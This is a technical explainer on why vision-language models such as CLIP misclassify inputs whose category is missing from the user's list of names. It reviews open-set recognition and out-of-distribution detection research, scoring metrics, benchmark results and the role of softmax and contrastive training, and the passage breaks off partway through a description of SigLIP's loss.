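# Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection in vision-language models: why these models misclassify novel inputs

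## What makes an input novel to a vision-language model?

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model trained on images together with text. Many of these models can classify an image by choosing the best fit from a list of category names that the user supplies. Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection are terms from two research traditions for the problem of what to do when none of the names fits. Suppose a system sorts photographs into "cat", "dog" and "horse", and someone uploads a zebra. Without some extra mechanism, the system will probably call the zebra a horse. It should instead decline to classify the zebra, while still sorting cats, dogs and horses correctly.

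### How a contrastive model names a picture

The best-known model of this sort is OpenAI's CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021). It has two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and the text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, measures how well the picture and text match. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

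The encoders learn from 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. Each training step compares every image in a batch of 32,768 pairs with every text in the batch, which makes over a billion combinations. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of all the others. Models trained this way are called contrastive models. Nobody has to label the images, because the text that came with each one serves as its label.

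A trained contrastive model can classify pictures for a task it never trained on, which the field calls zero-shot classification:

1. The user writes down the category names. This finite list is the query set. Each name goes into a short sentence, the prompt, such as "A photo of a dog."
2. The text encoder turns each prompt into a vector.
3. The image encoder turns the picture into a vector, and the program computes its cosine similarity with every text vector.
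4. The name with the highest similarity wins.

The prompt matters because captions on the internet are rarely one word long. It added 1.3% to accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The prompt can also make clear which meaning of a word is intended, such as whether "boxer" refers to an athlete or a breed of dog. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training pictures.

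To get probabilities, the program puts the similarities through a function called the softmax. For a picture with vector $v$ and category names with text vectors $t_1, \dots, t_K$, the probability of name $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\cos(v, t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\cos(v, t_j)/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature, a small number that exaggerates differences between similarities. The probabilities always add up to 1 over the names in the query set. The zebra's do too, and no share is left over for "none of these".

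Generative models, of which GPT-4V and LLaVA are early examples, take a picture and a question and write an answer in words. Radford and colleagues first trained a model to write the caption of each picture, but gave that up because the model learned to recognise ImageNet classes too slowly for the computing power it used. A generative model needs no query set, and in principle it can write "zebra" or "I don't know". A user can still impose a list by asking a multiple-choice question, and the zebra problem returns if the list omits the correct answer.

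### Two research traditions

In *Toward Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013) gave the first formal definition of open-set recognition, eight years before CLIP. They distinguish classification, which sorts inputs among a given set of classes, from recognition, which picks out a few classes of interest from a vast number of other things. A recogniser must therefore be able to reject inputs that belong to none of its classes, rather than always return the most likely class.

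Their illustration is a classifier that draws a plane with the dogs in its training data on one side and the frogs and birds on the other. Everything on the dog side then counts as a dog, however far it lies from any dog the classifier has trained on, and a raccoon may well land there. Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from the training data open space. Open space risk is the share of the territory labelled "dog" that lies in open space. Open-set recognition then means finding the classifier that minimises

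$$\text{open space risk} + \lambda \times \text{error on the training data}$$

with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Both terms have to be there: a classifier that accepted only near-copies of its training photographs would run very little open space risk, and would be useless.

They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

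If a sorter is trained to identify three animals and is shown only those three, openness is zero. It rises to 57% if the sorter encounters thirty kinds of object in use. They say openness can approach 100% for almost any unconstrained real-world problem.

The other tradition began with Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They asked whether one can predict that a test example comes from a different distribution than the training data. Their baseline used the classifier's largest softmax probability, treating a low value as a sign that the example was out-of-distribution. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, credit them with introducing the term "out-of-distribution detection".

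Open-set recognition and OOD detection differ mostly in how researchers test models. In OOD detection, researchers train on one dataset and take unknown inputs from others. For example, they might train a model on ten classes of small photographs and then show it house numbers or textures. In open-set recognition, they split a single dataset. In one benchmark from the *OpenOOD* (2022) collection, a model is trained on six of the ten handwritten digits and tested on all ten, with results averaged over five different splits. Unknown inputs in open-set tests therefore tend to resemble the known ones, such as a zebra shown to a model trained on horses (near-OOD), whereas older OOD tests often used plainly different inputs, such as a teapot (far-OOD).

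The distinction between open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection seems to matter less than one might expect. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, ran methods from each field on the other's tests and found that those that did well on one were likely to do well on the other. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the two tasks "generally interchangeable" for classification. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat open-set recognition as the subset of OOD detection in which new classes come from the same domain as the old. Under all three accounts, the system must classify known classes correctly and reject the rest.

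### From the training set to the query set

Under the two original definitions, an input is novel if its class was missing from the training data or if it comes from a different distribution than that data. These definitions are clear for a classifier trained on ten classes, but they don't work for CLIP. Its 400 million training images from the internet presumably include many zebras, so by the first definition a zebra is not novel. This might suggest that such a model has no open-set problem.

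Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, reject that conclusion. They argue that the limit has moved from a finite training set to a finite query set. An input is unknown when its category is missing from the list the user supplied, however often that category appeared in training. They test each photograph twice on the same model, once with the full list of names and once with the correct name deleted, which changes the photograph from known to unknown. In the second test, any class the model picks is an open-set error, meaning that an unknown input has been assigned to a known class. The models they tested often made such errors with high confidence.

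In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), Miyai, Yang and colleagues apply the same idea to OOD detection with CLIP, which they define as detecting samples that belong to none of the class names the user provides. Yang and colleagues had earlier classified five related tasks by the kind of change each detects, whether the known data form one class or several, whether the system must also classify those data, and whether it has all the data from the start. Miyai and colleagues keep the five tasks and examine what happened to each after researchers began using CLIP.

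| Task | What it looks for | State of work with CLIP, mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | A familiar object in an abnormal state, such as a defective factory part | Active |
| Novelty detection | Inputs from new categories, with no need to tell the known ones apart | Little work; scores near 99% on common one-class tests |
| Open-set recognition | New categories, while classifying the known ones | Absorbed into "hard" OOD detection |
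| OOD detection | The same, by tradition with unknown inputs from other datasets | Very active |
| Outlier detection | Odd items in a collection available all at once | Little work |

The survey uses "hard" OOD detection to mean tests that split one dataset's classes, which used to be called open-set tests. Its verdict on open-set recognition rests on a count of papers at leading venues up to June 2024, which found none on that task using a vision-language model. The problem remains under the new name, and Miller and colleagues still used the old one that year. The journal version of the survey (2025) keeps the main finding that the demanding problems now lie in OOD detection and anomaly detection. For generative models, Miyai and colleagues describe a further offshoot, unsolvable problem detection, in which the model should withhold an answer when the right option is missing, the options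 have nothing to do with the question, or the question does not match the picture.

### Rare concepts and unfamiliar styles

Defining novelty by the query set leaves out two things that people also mean by "novel".

An input can be novel because its concept was rare or absent in pre-training, even though its name may well be on the list of candidate labels. If a pathologist gives CLIP the names "tumour" and "healthy tissue" and a slide of a lymph node, the slide counts as known, but the model may have seen very little relevant training data. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP was quite weak at detecting lymph node tumours and classifying satellite images. Its results on tasks with fine distinctions were uneven. Compared with simple classifiers trained with labels on an older network's features, it was over 20% better on cars and food but over 10% worse on flowers and aircraft.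 They suspected that the amount of relevant training material explained most of this unevenness, but they did not measure how often each concept occurred, so the evidence is indirect. Their method of collecting data at least makes the explanation plausible. They searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, built up from words that occur at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. They kept up to 20,000 pairs per query, which limited the number of examples of common concepts but did not guarantee a minimum for rare ones.

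Miyai and colleagues say that, for CLIP, whether a sample counts as OOD is completely unrelated to the pre-training data. This is true by definition, but whether a model handles an unlisted zebra and an unlisted deep-sea worm equally well is an empirical question.

An input can also be novel because it shows a familiar class in an unfamiliar style, such as a dog in a charcoal sketch. Researchers call this covariate shift, and they call the appearance of new classes semantic shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the usual short definitions. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same, while under semantic shift, classes appear that were unseen in training. For a contrastive model, "unseen in training" has to be read as "missing from the query set". The formal definitions differ slightly. Wang and colleagues define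 semantic shift as a change in the labels with the distribution of images held fixed, whereas Yang and colleagues point out that new classes bring new images with them. The second view seems closer to practice, since images of a new class, such as zebras, differ from images of a known class, such as horses.

Under the query-set definition, a detector should not flag the charcoal drawing of a dog, because "dog" is on the list. Tests of full-spectrum OOD detection follow the same rule and count corrupted or restyled pictures of known classes as known. Wang and colleagues also run tests in which the detector should flag a change of style, and they propose a separate measure for the tension between the two aims. A reported detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which convention the test followed. Some critics now argue that category is the wrong criterion for models trained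 this broadly, but their argument depends on how the benchmarks are built.

### Scores, thresholds and ten photographs

Nearly every detector works by the same rule. It computes a score for the picture, accepts the picture as known if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise rejects it. Take the largest softmax probability as the score, the query set "cat", "dog", "horse", and ten photographs with invented results:

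| Photograph | Name with the highest similarity | Score | Known class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | cat | 0.98 | yes |
| Dog | dog | 0.95 | yes |
| Horse | horse | 0.91 | yes |
| Zebra | horse | 0.88 | no |
| Cat | cat | 0.84 | yes |
| Dog | dog | 0.72 | yes |
| Fox | dog | 0.66 | no |
| Horse | horse | 0.55 | yes |
| Teapot | cat | 0.41 | no |
| Bridge | horse | 0.38 | no |

At a threshold of 0.55, the system accepts eight photographs, of which six are known. Precision, the share of accepted inputs that are known, is 6/8, or 75%. Recall, the share of known inputs that the system accepts, is 100%. Raising the threshold to 0.90 rejects the zebra and the fox, so precision rises to 100%, but it also rejects three known animals, so recall drops to 50%. No threshold gives 100% on both, because the zebra scores higher than three of the known animals.

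FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs that a system accepts when its threshold is set to keep 95% of known inputs, so lower is better. With only six known photographs, keeping 95% means keeping all six. The threshold is then 0.55, two of the four unknown photographs pass, and FPR95 is 50%. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which used the measure early on, reported that its method lowered FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%.

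AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. Six known and four unknown photographs make 24 pairs. The zebra scores below three of the known animals, the fox below five, and the teapot and the bridge below all six, so 20 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 83%. Random scoring would average 50%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can do well even if its probabilities are unrealistic. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%, yet the AUROC for telling noise from digits was 90%, because real digits mostly scored even higher.

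Unlike the other measures, precision depends on the number of unknown inputs. If the example had forty unknown photographs instead of four, with the same spread of scores, AUROC would stay at 83% and FPR95 at 50%. But twenty unknown photographs would pass at the 0.55 threshold alongside the six known ones, and precision would fall from 75% to 23%. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other. Partly for this reason, Miller and colleagues chose precision and recall as their main measures. They report precision at 95% recall and recall at 95% precision, which are 75% and 50% for the original ten photographs. They also count as positives only the known inputs that the model classifies correctly, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel count every known input in their image tests. A cat that the model classifies as a dog is therefore included in Hendrycks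 and Gimpel's calculation but left out of Miller and colleagues' calculation.

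## How often do these models take an unknown object for a known one?

Without a threshold, these models take every unknown object for a known one, because they always choose the best match on their list of names. The score for that wrong name varies. If wrong names always scored lower than right ones, a threshold would solve the problem. Miller and colleagues provide the most direct measurement of how far this is from being true.

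### Deleting the right answer

Each model classified the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet twice, once with the full list of names and once with the correct name deleted. A good system should keep the correct answers from the first run and reject every answer from the second. The test measures how well a threshold on the score separates the two groups.

Because the same photographs serve as both known and unknown inputs, a detector cannot succeed by spotting a difference in style between two datasets. The test is also severe because ImageNet has classes for Siamese, Persian, Egyptian and tiger cats, so deleting "Siamese cat" leaves three similar classes on the list. Many of the unknown inputs are therefore near-OOD. The test counts calling a Siamese cat Persian as the same error as calling it a teapot, although the first mistake is milder. It also relies on accurate labels, since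 an answer that describes something else in the photograph still counts as wrong.

Miller and colleagues tested CLIP and five other models that compare images with text, using up to three scores for each: the largest softmax probability, the raw cosine similarity, and the entropy of the probabilities, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one name. The table gives the best result from any of these scores.

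| Model | Accuracy with the full list | AUROC | Precision at 95% recall | Recall at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% | 80.2% | 46.2% | 3.4% |
| CoCa | 63.4% | 80.5% | 46.8% | 3.5% |
| ALIGN | 65.2% | 81.0% | 48.1% | 8.6% |
| SigLIP | 75.7% | 81.0% | 52.1% | 2.2% |
| ImageBind | 76.8% | 84.3% | 56.3% | 5.6% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% | 85.4% | 58.4% | 11.1% |

If the threshold is set to keep 95% of CLIP's correct answers, precision is 46.2%, so more than half of the accepted answers are open-set errors. The system accepts about 29,500 correct answers and about 34,300 errors, and those errors make up 69% of all the photographs whose name was missing. For LanguageBind, the best of the six models, that share is about 53%. The threshold improves CLIP's precision only modestly, since accepting every answer would give 38%.

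A user who wants 95% of accepted answers to be correct has to reject nearly all of a model's correct answers. CLIP keeps 3.4% of its correct answers (about 1,050 of 31,023), and LanguageBind keeps 11.1%. SigLIP's figure is 2.2% in two of the same paper's tables and 5.2% in another. These percentages are for a test with equal numbers of known and unknown inputs.

SigLIP scores each name separately instead of using a softmax, so its scores do not have to add up to 1 and it can give every name on the list a low score. Even so, its open-set results are no better than expected from its accuracy.

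Raw cosine similarity did worst wherever more than one score was tested. With this score, a threshold strict enough for 95% precision kept only 0.1% of CLIP's correct answers, and no threshold gave ALIGN 95% precision. At least on ImageNet, the best name's lead over the other names is more informative than its own similarity to the image.

CLIP's softmax score seems to be about as weak at catching unknown objects as it is at catching ordinary misclassifications, where the right name was on the list and the model chose another. Miller and colleagues measured both. With ordinary mistakes, CLIP keeps 30.0% of its correct answers at 95% precision, compared with 3.4% in the open-set test. They suspect that open-set errors are more often overconfident, but part of the gap arises because the open-set test has 50,000 errors by design, while CLIP made only 18,977 ordinary mistakes. At the threshold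 that keeps 95% of correct answers, about 71% of ordinary mistakes are also accepted, slightly more than the 69% of open-set errors. AUROC, which does not depend on the counts, is 80.7% for ordinary mistakes and 79.7% for open-set errors. Any special difficulty with unknown objects is at the very highest scores, where a user who needs high precision would set the threshold.

### Why object detectors fail differently

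An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and names it. An open-vocabulary detector takes the names from a list that the user supplies, so it has the same weakness as CLIP. Miller and colleagues tested seven open-vocabulary detectors on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 labelled classes. For each picture, they removed every class it showed from the list. If a picture showed a dog and a bicycle, they removed both names and counted any box that the detector still drew as an open-set error.

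The detectors drew between 112,923 and 1,485,600 such boxes on 4,952 pictures, or about 23 to 300 per picture. Two detectors averaged exactly 300 boxes per picture and two others exactly 100, which suggests that the largest totals reflect limits on output, since the test set no minimum score. Six of the seven detectors already had a built-in "background" option for objects outside the list.

With the threshold set for 95% recall, the seven detectors had precision between 5.9% and 21.9%. VLDet, the best on this measure, would leave a user with about ten wrong boxes per picture, and OV-DETR, the worst, with about 48. With the threshold set for 95% precision, the detectors kept between 16.3% and 48.5% of their correct boxes, a far larger share than the classifiers kept of their correct predictions.

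Classifiers do relatively well when the user wants high recall, and detectors when the user wants high precision, because their scores are distributed differently. Classifiers give some open-set errors softmax scores as high as those of their best correct answers, so a threshold high enough to remove these errors leaves few correct answers. A detector's highest-scoring boxes include fewer errors, but many of its correct boxes have low scores. Keeping them requires lowering the threshold into the range where most of the wrong boxes score.

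The number of boxes matters too. A classifier gives one answer per picture, whereas a detector can give hundreds, so even a small share of its errors far outnumbers the correct boxes. At 95% recall, OV-DETR rejects about 84% of its open-set errors, but its precision is still only 5.9%. But the number of boxes cannot explain why detectors do better at high precision, because more errors should make high precision harder to reach. That result supports the explanation that classifiers are overconfident and detectors underconfident.

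With errors this numerous, AUROC is a poor guide. ViLD's is 97.0% with the softmax score, yet its precision at 95% recall is 7.5%.

### Do better classifiers reject better?

Earlier work found that conventional classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes are also better at rejecting unknown ones. If this holds for vision-language models, the open-set problem should shrink as the models improve, without anyone working on it directly.

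Among the six classifiers, the more accurate ones also perform better at open-set recognition. Miller and colleagues summarise performance over all thresholds by the area under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect score is 100%. The models' best scores range from 72.3% for CLIP to 81.7% for LanguageBind, and ranking the models by these scores gives exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Higher accuracy raises precision by itself because there are more correct answers to keep, but it does not raise AUROC in this way, and the AUROC ranking is almost the same.

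The relation between accuracy and AUROC is of limited use. From CLIP to LanguageBind, accuracy rises by 16 percentage points but AUROC by only 5. The relation also fails for a user who needs high precision. ImageBind is over 11 points more accurate than ALIGN but keeps fewer of its correct answers at 95% precision. Six models are also a small sample, and their size, training data and training method all vary together.

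The detectors' accuracy had no clear relation to how well they separated known objects from unknown ones. ViLD had the highest mean average precision, the usual measure of a detector's accuracy, but the lowest area under the precision-recall curve with the softmax score.

### Would a longer list help?

In principle, expanding the list until it named everything would leave no input unknown. Producing text vectors for tens of thousands of nouns takes little computation.

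Miller and colleagues tried a modest version. They lengthened the ImageNet list with nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy from general to specific. The added nouns shared a grandparent with ImageNet classes in the hierarchy, but not a parent. Over ten random selections, accuracy on known classes and open-set performance both fell as the list grew. The model could give the added nouns as answers. A different method adds words only so that the system can reject whatever matches them, and it has its own drawbacks.

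Accuracy falls because each added name gives the model another chance to be wrong. Ren, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this effect in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, keeping the correct name on the list in every test. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes that form 20 groups of five. One group is insects: bee, beetle, butterfly, caterpillar and cockroach. When a version of CLIP had only these five names to choose from, it classified 81.2% of the insect photographs correctly. Adding the names from the other 19 groups lowered accuracy on the same photographs to 57.0%, so about a quarter of them went from a correct name to a wrong one simply because more names were available.

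They defined two measures. Let $V_1, \dots, V_N$ be the groups of names. Extensibility is the average accuracy as the groups join the list one by one, each with its own photographs:

$$\text{extensibility} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Acc}(V_1 \cup \dots \cup V_i)\right]$$

where the expectation is over random orders of the groups. Stability keeps the photographs fixed. It takes those of one group $V$ and adds only the names of the $M$ other groups, $W_1, \dots, W_M$:

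$$\text{stability of } V = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathrm{Acc}(V \mid V \cup W_1 \cup \dots \cup W_i)\right]$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}(V \mid L)$ is the accuracy on the photographs of $V$ when the list is $L$. A model's stability is the average over all groups. Both measures average over short and long lists, so they understate the loss at full length.

The table compares several models on CIFAR-100. SLIP and DeCLIP are variants of CLIP with additional training objectives. CoOp adjusts the prompt using 16 labelled examples per class, which gives it an advantage over the others. The last column measures how close together the text vectors of the class names are, so a lower number means they are more spread out.

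| Model | Accuracy within each group | Extensibility | Stability | Spread of text vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-101) | 68.3% | 55.4% | 54.9% | −1.16 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 78.0% | 69.6% | 68.9% | −0.96 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 79.7% | 72.6% | 72.0% | −0.97 |
| SLIP (ViT-B/16) | 63.9% | 51.1% | 50.4% | −2.86 |
| DeCLIP (ViT-B/32) | 78.7% | 70.8% | 70.4% | −2.96 |
| CoOp (ViT-B/16) | 83.6% | 76.9% | 76.7% | −3.16 |

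The drop is much larger for some groups than for others. For CLIP (ViT-B/32), stability was 21 points lower than accuracy within the group for medium-sized mammals such as foxes and skunks, but only half a point lower for flowers. This suggests that the length of the list matters less than whether it contains close competitors.

A test with whole datasets gave a similar result. When Ren and colleagues combined the class names of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, stability was 25 to 34 points below the original accuracy. When they combined the class names of flower, pet and car datasets, it stayed within 0.1 points of that accuracy, apparently because CLIP rarely confuses these categories with one another.

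Some of the accuracy lost in the general-purpose combination comes from the scoring. CIFAR-10 has a class "cat" and ImageNet has "tiger cat", so a model can lose a point for an answer that is more specific than the label. The same problem may affect Ren and colleagues' most dramatic result. They searched WordNet for the three nouns that would most reduce CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10, and adding "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae" reduced it by 52.7 points. They attribute the drop to CLIP handling abstract words poorly. But Equidae is the horse family, so "equidae" is a correct label for a CIFAR-10 picture of a horse. A list of every noun would contain many such overlaps, and someone would have to decide which answers count as the same.

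### Small margins

Ren and colleagues trace the instability to the margin, which is the similarity between a picture and its correct name minus the similarity between the picture and the best wrong name. The model is right when the margin is positive. On CIFAR-100, the cosine similarity between a picture and a class name averaged 0.20, and only 0.26 for correct pairs. The median margin was 0.005. With margins this small, adding a name that matches a picture even slightly better than the correct one causes the model to misclassify it.

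They blame the text side in particular. CLIP's training has no term that pushes texts directly away from each other, so the vectors for class names lie close together. If all pairs of names were equally far apart, CLIP's spread of −0.96 would correspond to a cosine similarity of about 0.76 between names, and CoOp's −3.16 to about 0.21.

The small margins were measured directly, but the evidence that crowded text vectors cause the instability is mixed. CoOp has the most widely spread vectors and the best results, but it also had labelled examples of every class. DeCLIP's vectors are spread much more widely than those of the CLIP model of the same size, yet it loses 7.9 points of accuracy as the list grows, compared with CLIP's 8.4. SLIP's vectors are also well spread, and it loses 12.8 points, although it had less training data. Ren and colleagues tried a remedy that mixes each class name's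 text vector with those of captions from similar training images. It doubled the median margin to 0.01. For CLIP (ViT-B/32) on CIFAR-100, extensibility rose by 1.3 points, but accuracy on the short lists also improved, which accounts for half a point of that gain. Crowded text vectors are probably part of the explanation, but spreading them out recovers little of the loss.

The length of the list of names also affects how many unknown inputs a system accepts. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) ran CLIP (ViT-B/16) with all 1,000 ImageNet names and with a set of 200, against unknown pictures from the same sources. They scored the pictures with MCM, a variant of the largest softmax probability with a larger temperature, and used the threshold that keeps 95% of known inputs. With 200 names, CLIP accepted 53.3% of the pictures in NINCO, a collection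 of near-OOD images. With 1,000 names, it accepted 79.9%. For iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs that counts as far-OOD, the share rose from 6.0% to 31.9%. The known pictures also differ between the two runs and are easier to classify with 200 names, so the length of the list is not the only cause.

De la Jara and colleagues also drew random subsets of the ImageNet classes while holding the unknown pictures fixed. As the number of classes grew, the highest raw similarity fell further behind MCM as a score. Raw similarity can be expected to suffer because adding a class name never lowers an unknown picture's best match and sometimes raises it. A known picture usually has a good match already, so it gains less.

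Fine-tuning a model with an incomplete list of names can also leave it with a lasting bias. In *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation*, Qin, Tang and colleagues (2026) consider a model that adapts to unlabelled wildlife pictures with the names of only some of the species in them. Because the model labels the pictures itself, it may give the missing species the names of listed ones and then learn from those labels. Adding the missing names afterwards does not fully undo the bias.

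### Newer encoders

Miller and colleagues and Ren and colleagues tested models from 2021 to 2023. No one appears to have repeated the test with the deleted name on newer encoders, such as Google's SigLIP 2 or Meta's Perception Encoder and Meta CLIP 2, all from 2025. The closest substitute is the 2026 comparison by De la Jara and colleagues, which covers SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder but not Meta CLIP 2. It takes unknown inputs from other datasets and counts all known pictures, not only those that the model classifies correctly. The table gives FPR95, the share of unknown inputs accepted, with MCM as the score.

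| Known classes | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 60.7% | 52.1% | 51.1% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 34.8% | 19.2% | 25.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.3% | 16.6% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.8% | 85.7% | 35.3% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 31.5% | 88.9% | 37.5% |

On the full ImageNet list, the newer encoders accept about nine percentage points fewer unknown inputs than CLIP, but they still accept half of them. Unknown inputs that resemble the known classes are still the hardest to reject. SigLIP 2 accepted 65.8% of the NINCO pictures and Perception Encoder accepted 71.0%, compared with 30.8% and 28.5% for OpenImage-O, a far-OOD collection. The deleted-name test consists largely of near-OOD inputs, so the newer encoders would probably do better on it than CLIP did, but still not do well.

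The progress is also uneven. With handwritten digits as the known classes, SigLIP 2 accepts nearly three times as many unknown inputs as CLIP. This failure depends on both the model and the score. When the score is the highest raw similarity, SigLIP 2 accepts only 10.0% of the unknown inputs, while CLIP accepts 23.4%.

A related benchmark, from *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tests whether newer encoders recognise more unusual concepts than older ones. This matters because a longer list of names helps only if the model can match a picture with the right one. The benchmark pairs pictures with 560 phrases for concepts that standard datasets tend to miss, including recent things, fictional things and fine textures. A concept counts as recognised if the similarity between picture and phrase exceeds a threshold, which is set for each model so that 95% of ordinary pictures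 don't exceed it for any phrase.

Among 37 encoders from 2021 to 2025, newer models were not always better. On the harder half of the benchmark, SigLIP 2 models recognised 52.4% on average and the original SigLIP models 44.9%, but the best result, 59.6%, came from a 2023 EVA-CLIP model. The benchmark is somewhat unfair to the oldest models, because Luo and colleagues selected the hard pictures for scoring low on similarity in one of OpenAI's original CLIP models. They also kept the usual noise in web search results when collecting pictures, so some of the pictures that no model recognises may not show the concept.

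## Why does the model favour a listed category?

The model favours a listed category partly because it picks whichever one is most similar to the picture, and one always scores highest, even when none fits. It is harder to explain why the wrong category so often gets a high score. Researchers have proposed several causes, some supported by proofs and others only plausible guesses.

### No place for "none of these"

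*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) describes CLIP's classification as closed-world and gives the example of a tree that the model labels as a bird. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) had already pointed out this weakness in earlier deep neural networks, which researchers had designed for closed sets of classes. A threshold on the softmax probability helped somewhat but did not solve the problem of fooling images, which get a confident label despite looking meaningless to people. Generative models don't need a list of categories, so they can avoid being forced to choose a listed one, but word patterns learned from text can also lead them to wrong names.

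The softmax adds a second problem, because it ignores the overall level of similarity. Suppose an unknown picture has similarities of 0.22, 0.20 and 0.19 to the three names on the list. At a temperature of 0.01, the probability of the first name is

$$\frac{e^{22}}{e^{22}+e^{20}+e^{19}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}+e^{-3}} \approx 84\%$$

A picture with similarities of 0.32, 0.30 and 0.29 matches all three names much better, and its first name also gets exactly 84%. The same thing happens with any list and any shift $c$:

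$$\frac{e^{(s_k+c)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(s_j+c)/\tau}} = \frac{e^{c/\tau}\,e^{s_k/\tau}}{e^{c/\tau}\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}} = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The result depends only on how well the picture matches each name compared with the others. A picture that matches every name badly can therefore get a confident label if it matches one slightly better than the rest.

The softmax can't be the whole problem, because raw similarity did even worse in the deleted-name test of Miller and colleagues, even though it keeps the level that the softmax discards.

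That test also gives a rough idea of how many errors are due to the missing option alone. With the full list, CLIP named 62% of the photographs correctly, meaning that the image vector was closer to the true name than to any other. Once the true name was removed, every photograph had to get a wrong name, so 62% of CLIP's open-set errors occurred only because the true name was unavailable, and better object recognition would not have prevented them. For LanguageBind, the share is 78%.

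Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* that a limited list can make a model less sensitive to unknown inputs, because the listed names may not capture how those inputs differ from known ones. For example, a list of three animal names provides no direct measure of whether a picture has stripes.

### What contrastive training compares

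The level of similarity may be a poor guide because of what CLIP's training rewards. Take a batch of $n$ pictures and their $n$ texts, and let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between picture $i$ and text $j$. Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, write out the contrastive loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as a sum of two parts:

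$$L = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

CLIP's training loss has two parts. The first is small when the model picks the right text from the batch for each picture, and the second is small when it picks the right picture for each text. The right match is always in the batch, so CLIP is never trained to reject every text it is given for a picture.

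The loss also leaves some comparisons out. It compares the similarity of each true pair with that of false pairs that contain the same picture or the same text. It never directly compares a true pair with a false pair that has neither in common. An invented batch of three shows what can go wrong:

| | "a cat" | "a dog" | "a lymph node" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a cat | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
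| Picture of a dog | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Slide of a lymph node | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

At a temperature of 0.01, the softmax gives the right partner a probability above 99.9% in every row and every column. The loss is almost zero, so training has almost nothing left to correct. Yet the cat matches "a dog" (0.25) better than the slide matches its own text (0.20). If a user lists only "a dog" and "a lymph node", any threshold low enough to accept the slide will also accept the cat as a dog.

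The table proves only that the loss permits this. A real CLIP batch is far larger, and training compares each picture with many texts, which ties the levels together indirectly. Still, something like this does happen in practice: when Ming and colleagues plotted each picture's highest similarity to any name on the list, the values for known and unknown pictures overlapped. The claim that the contrastive loss causes this overlap is an inference. Training the same model on the same data with a different loss would test it directly.

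### A yes or no for every pair

Google's SigLIP has a loss of this different kind. Instead of choosing among the texts in a batch, it makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each pair, using the sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns any number into a probability:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\,\sigma\!\left(y_{ij}\left(\frac{s_{ij}}{\tau}+b\right)\right)$$

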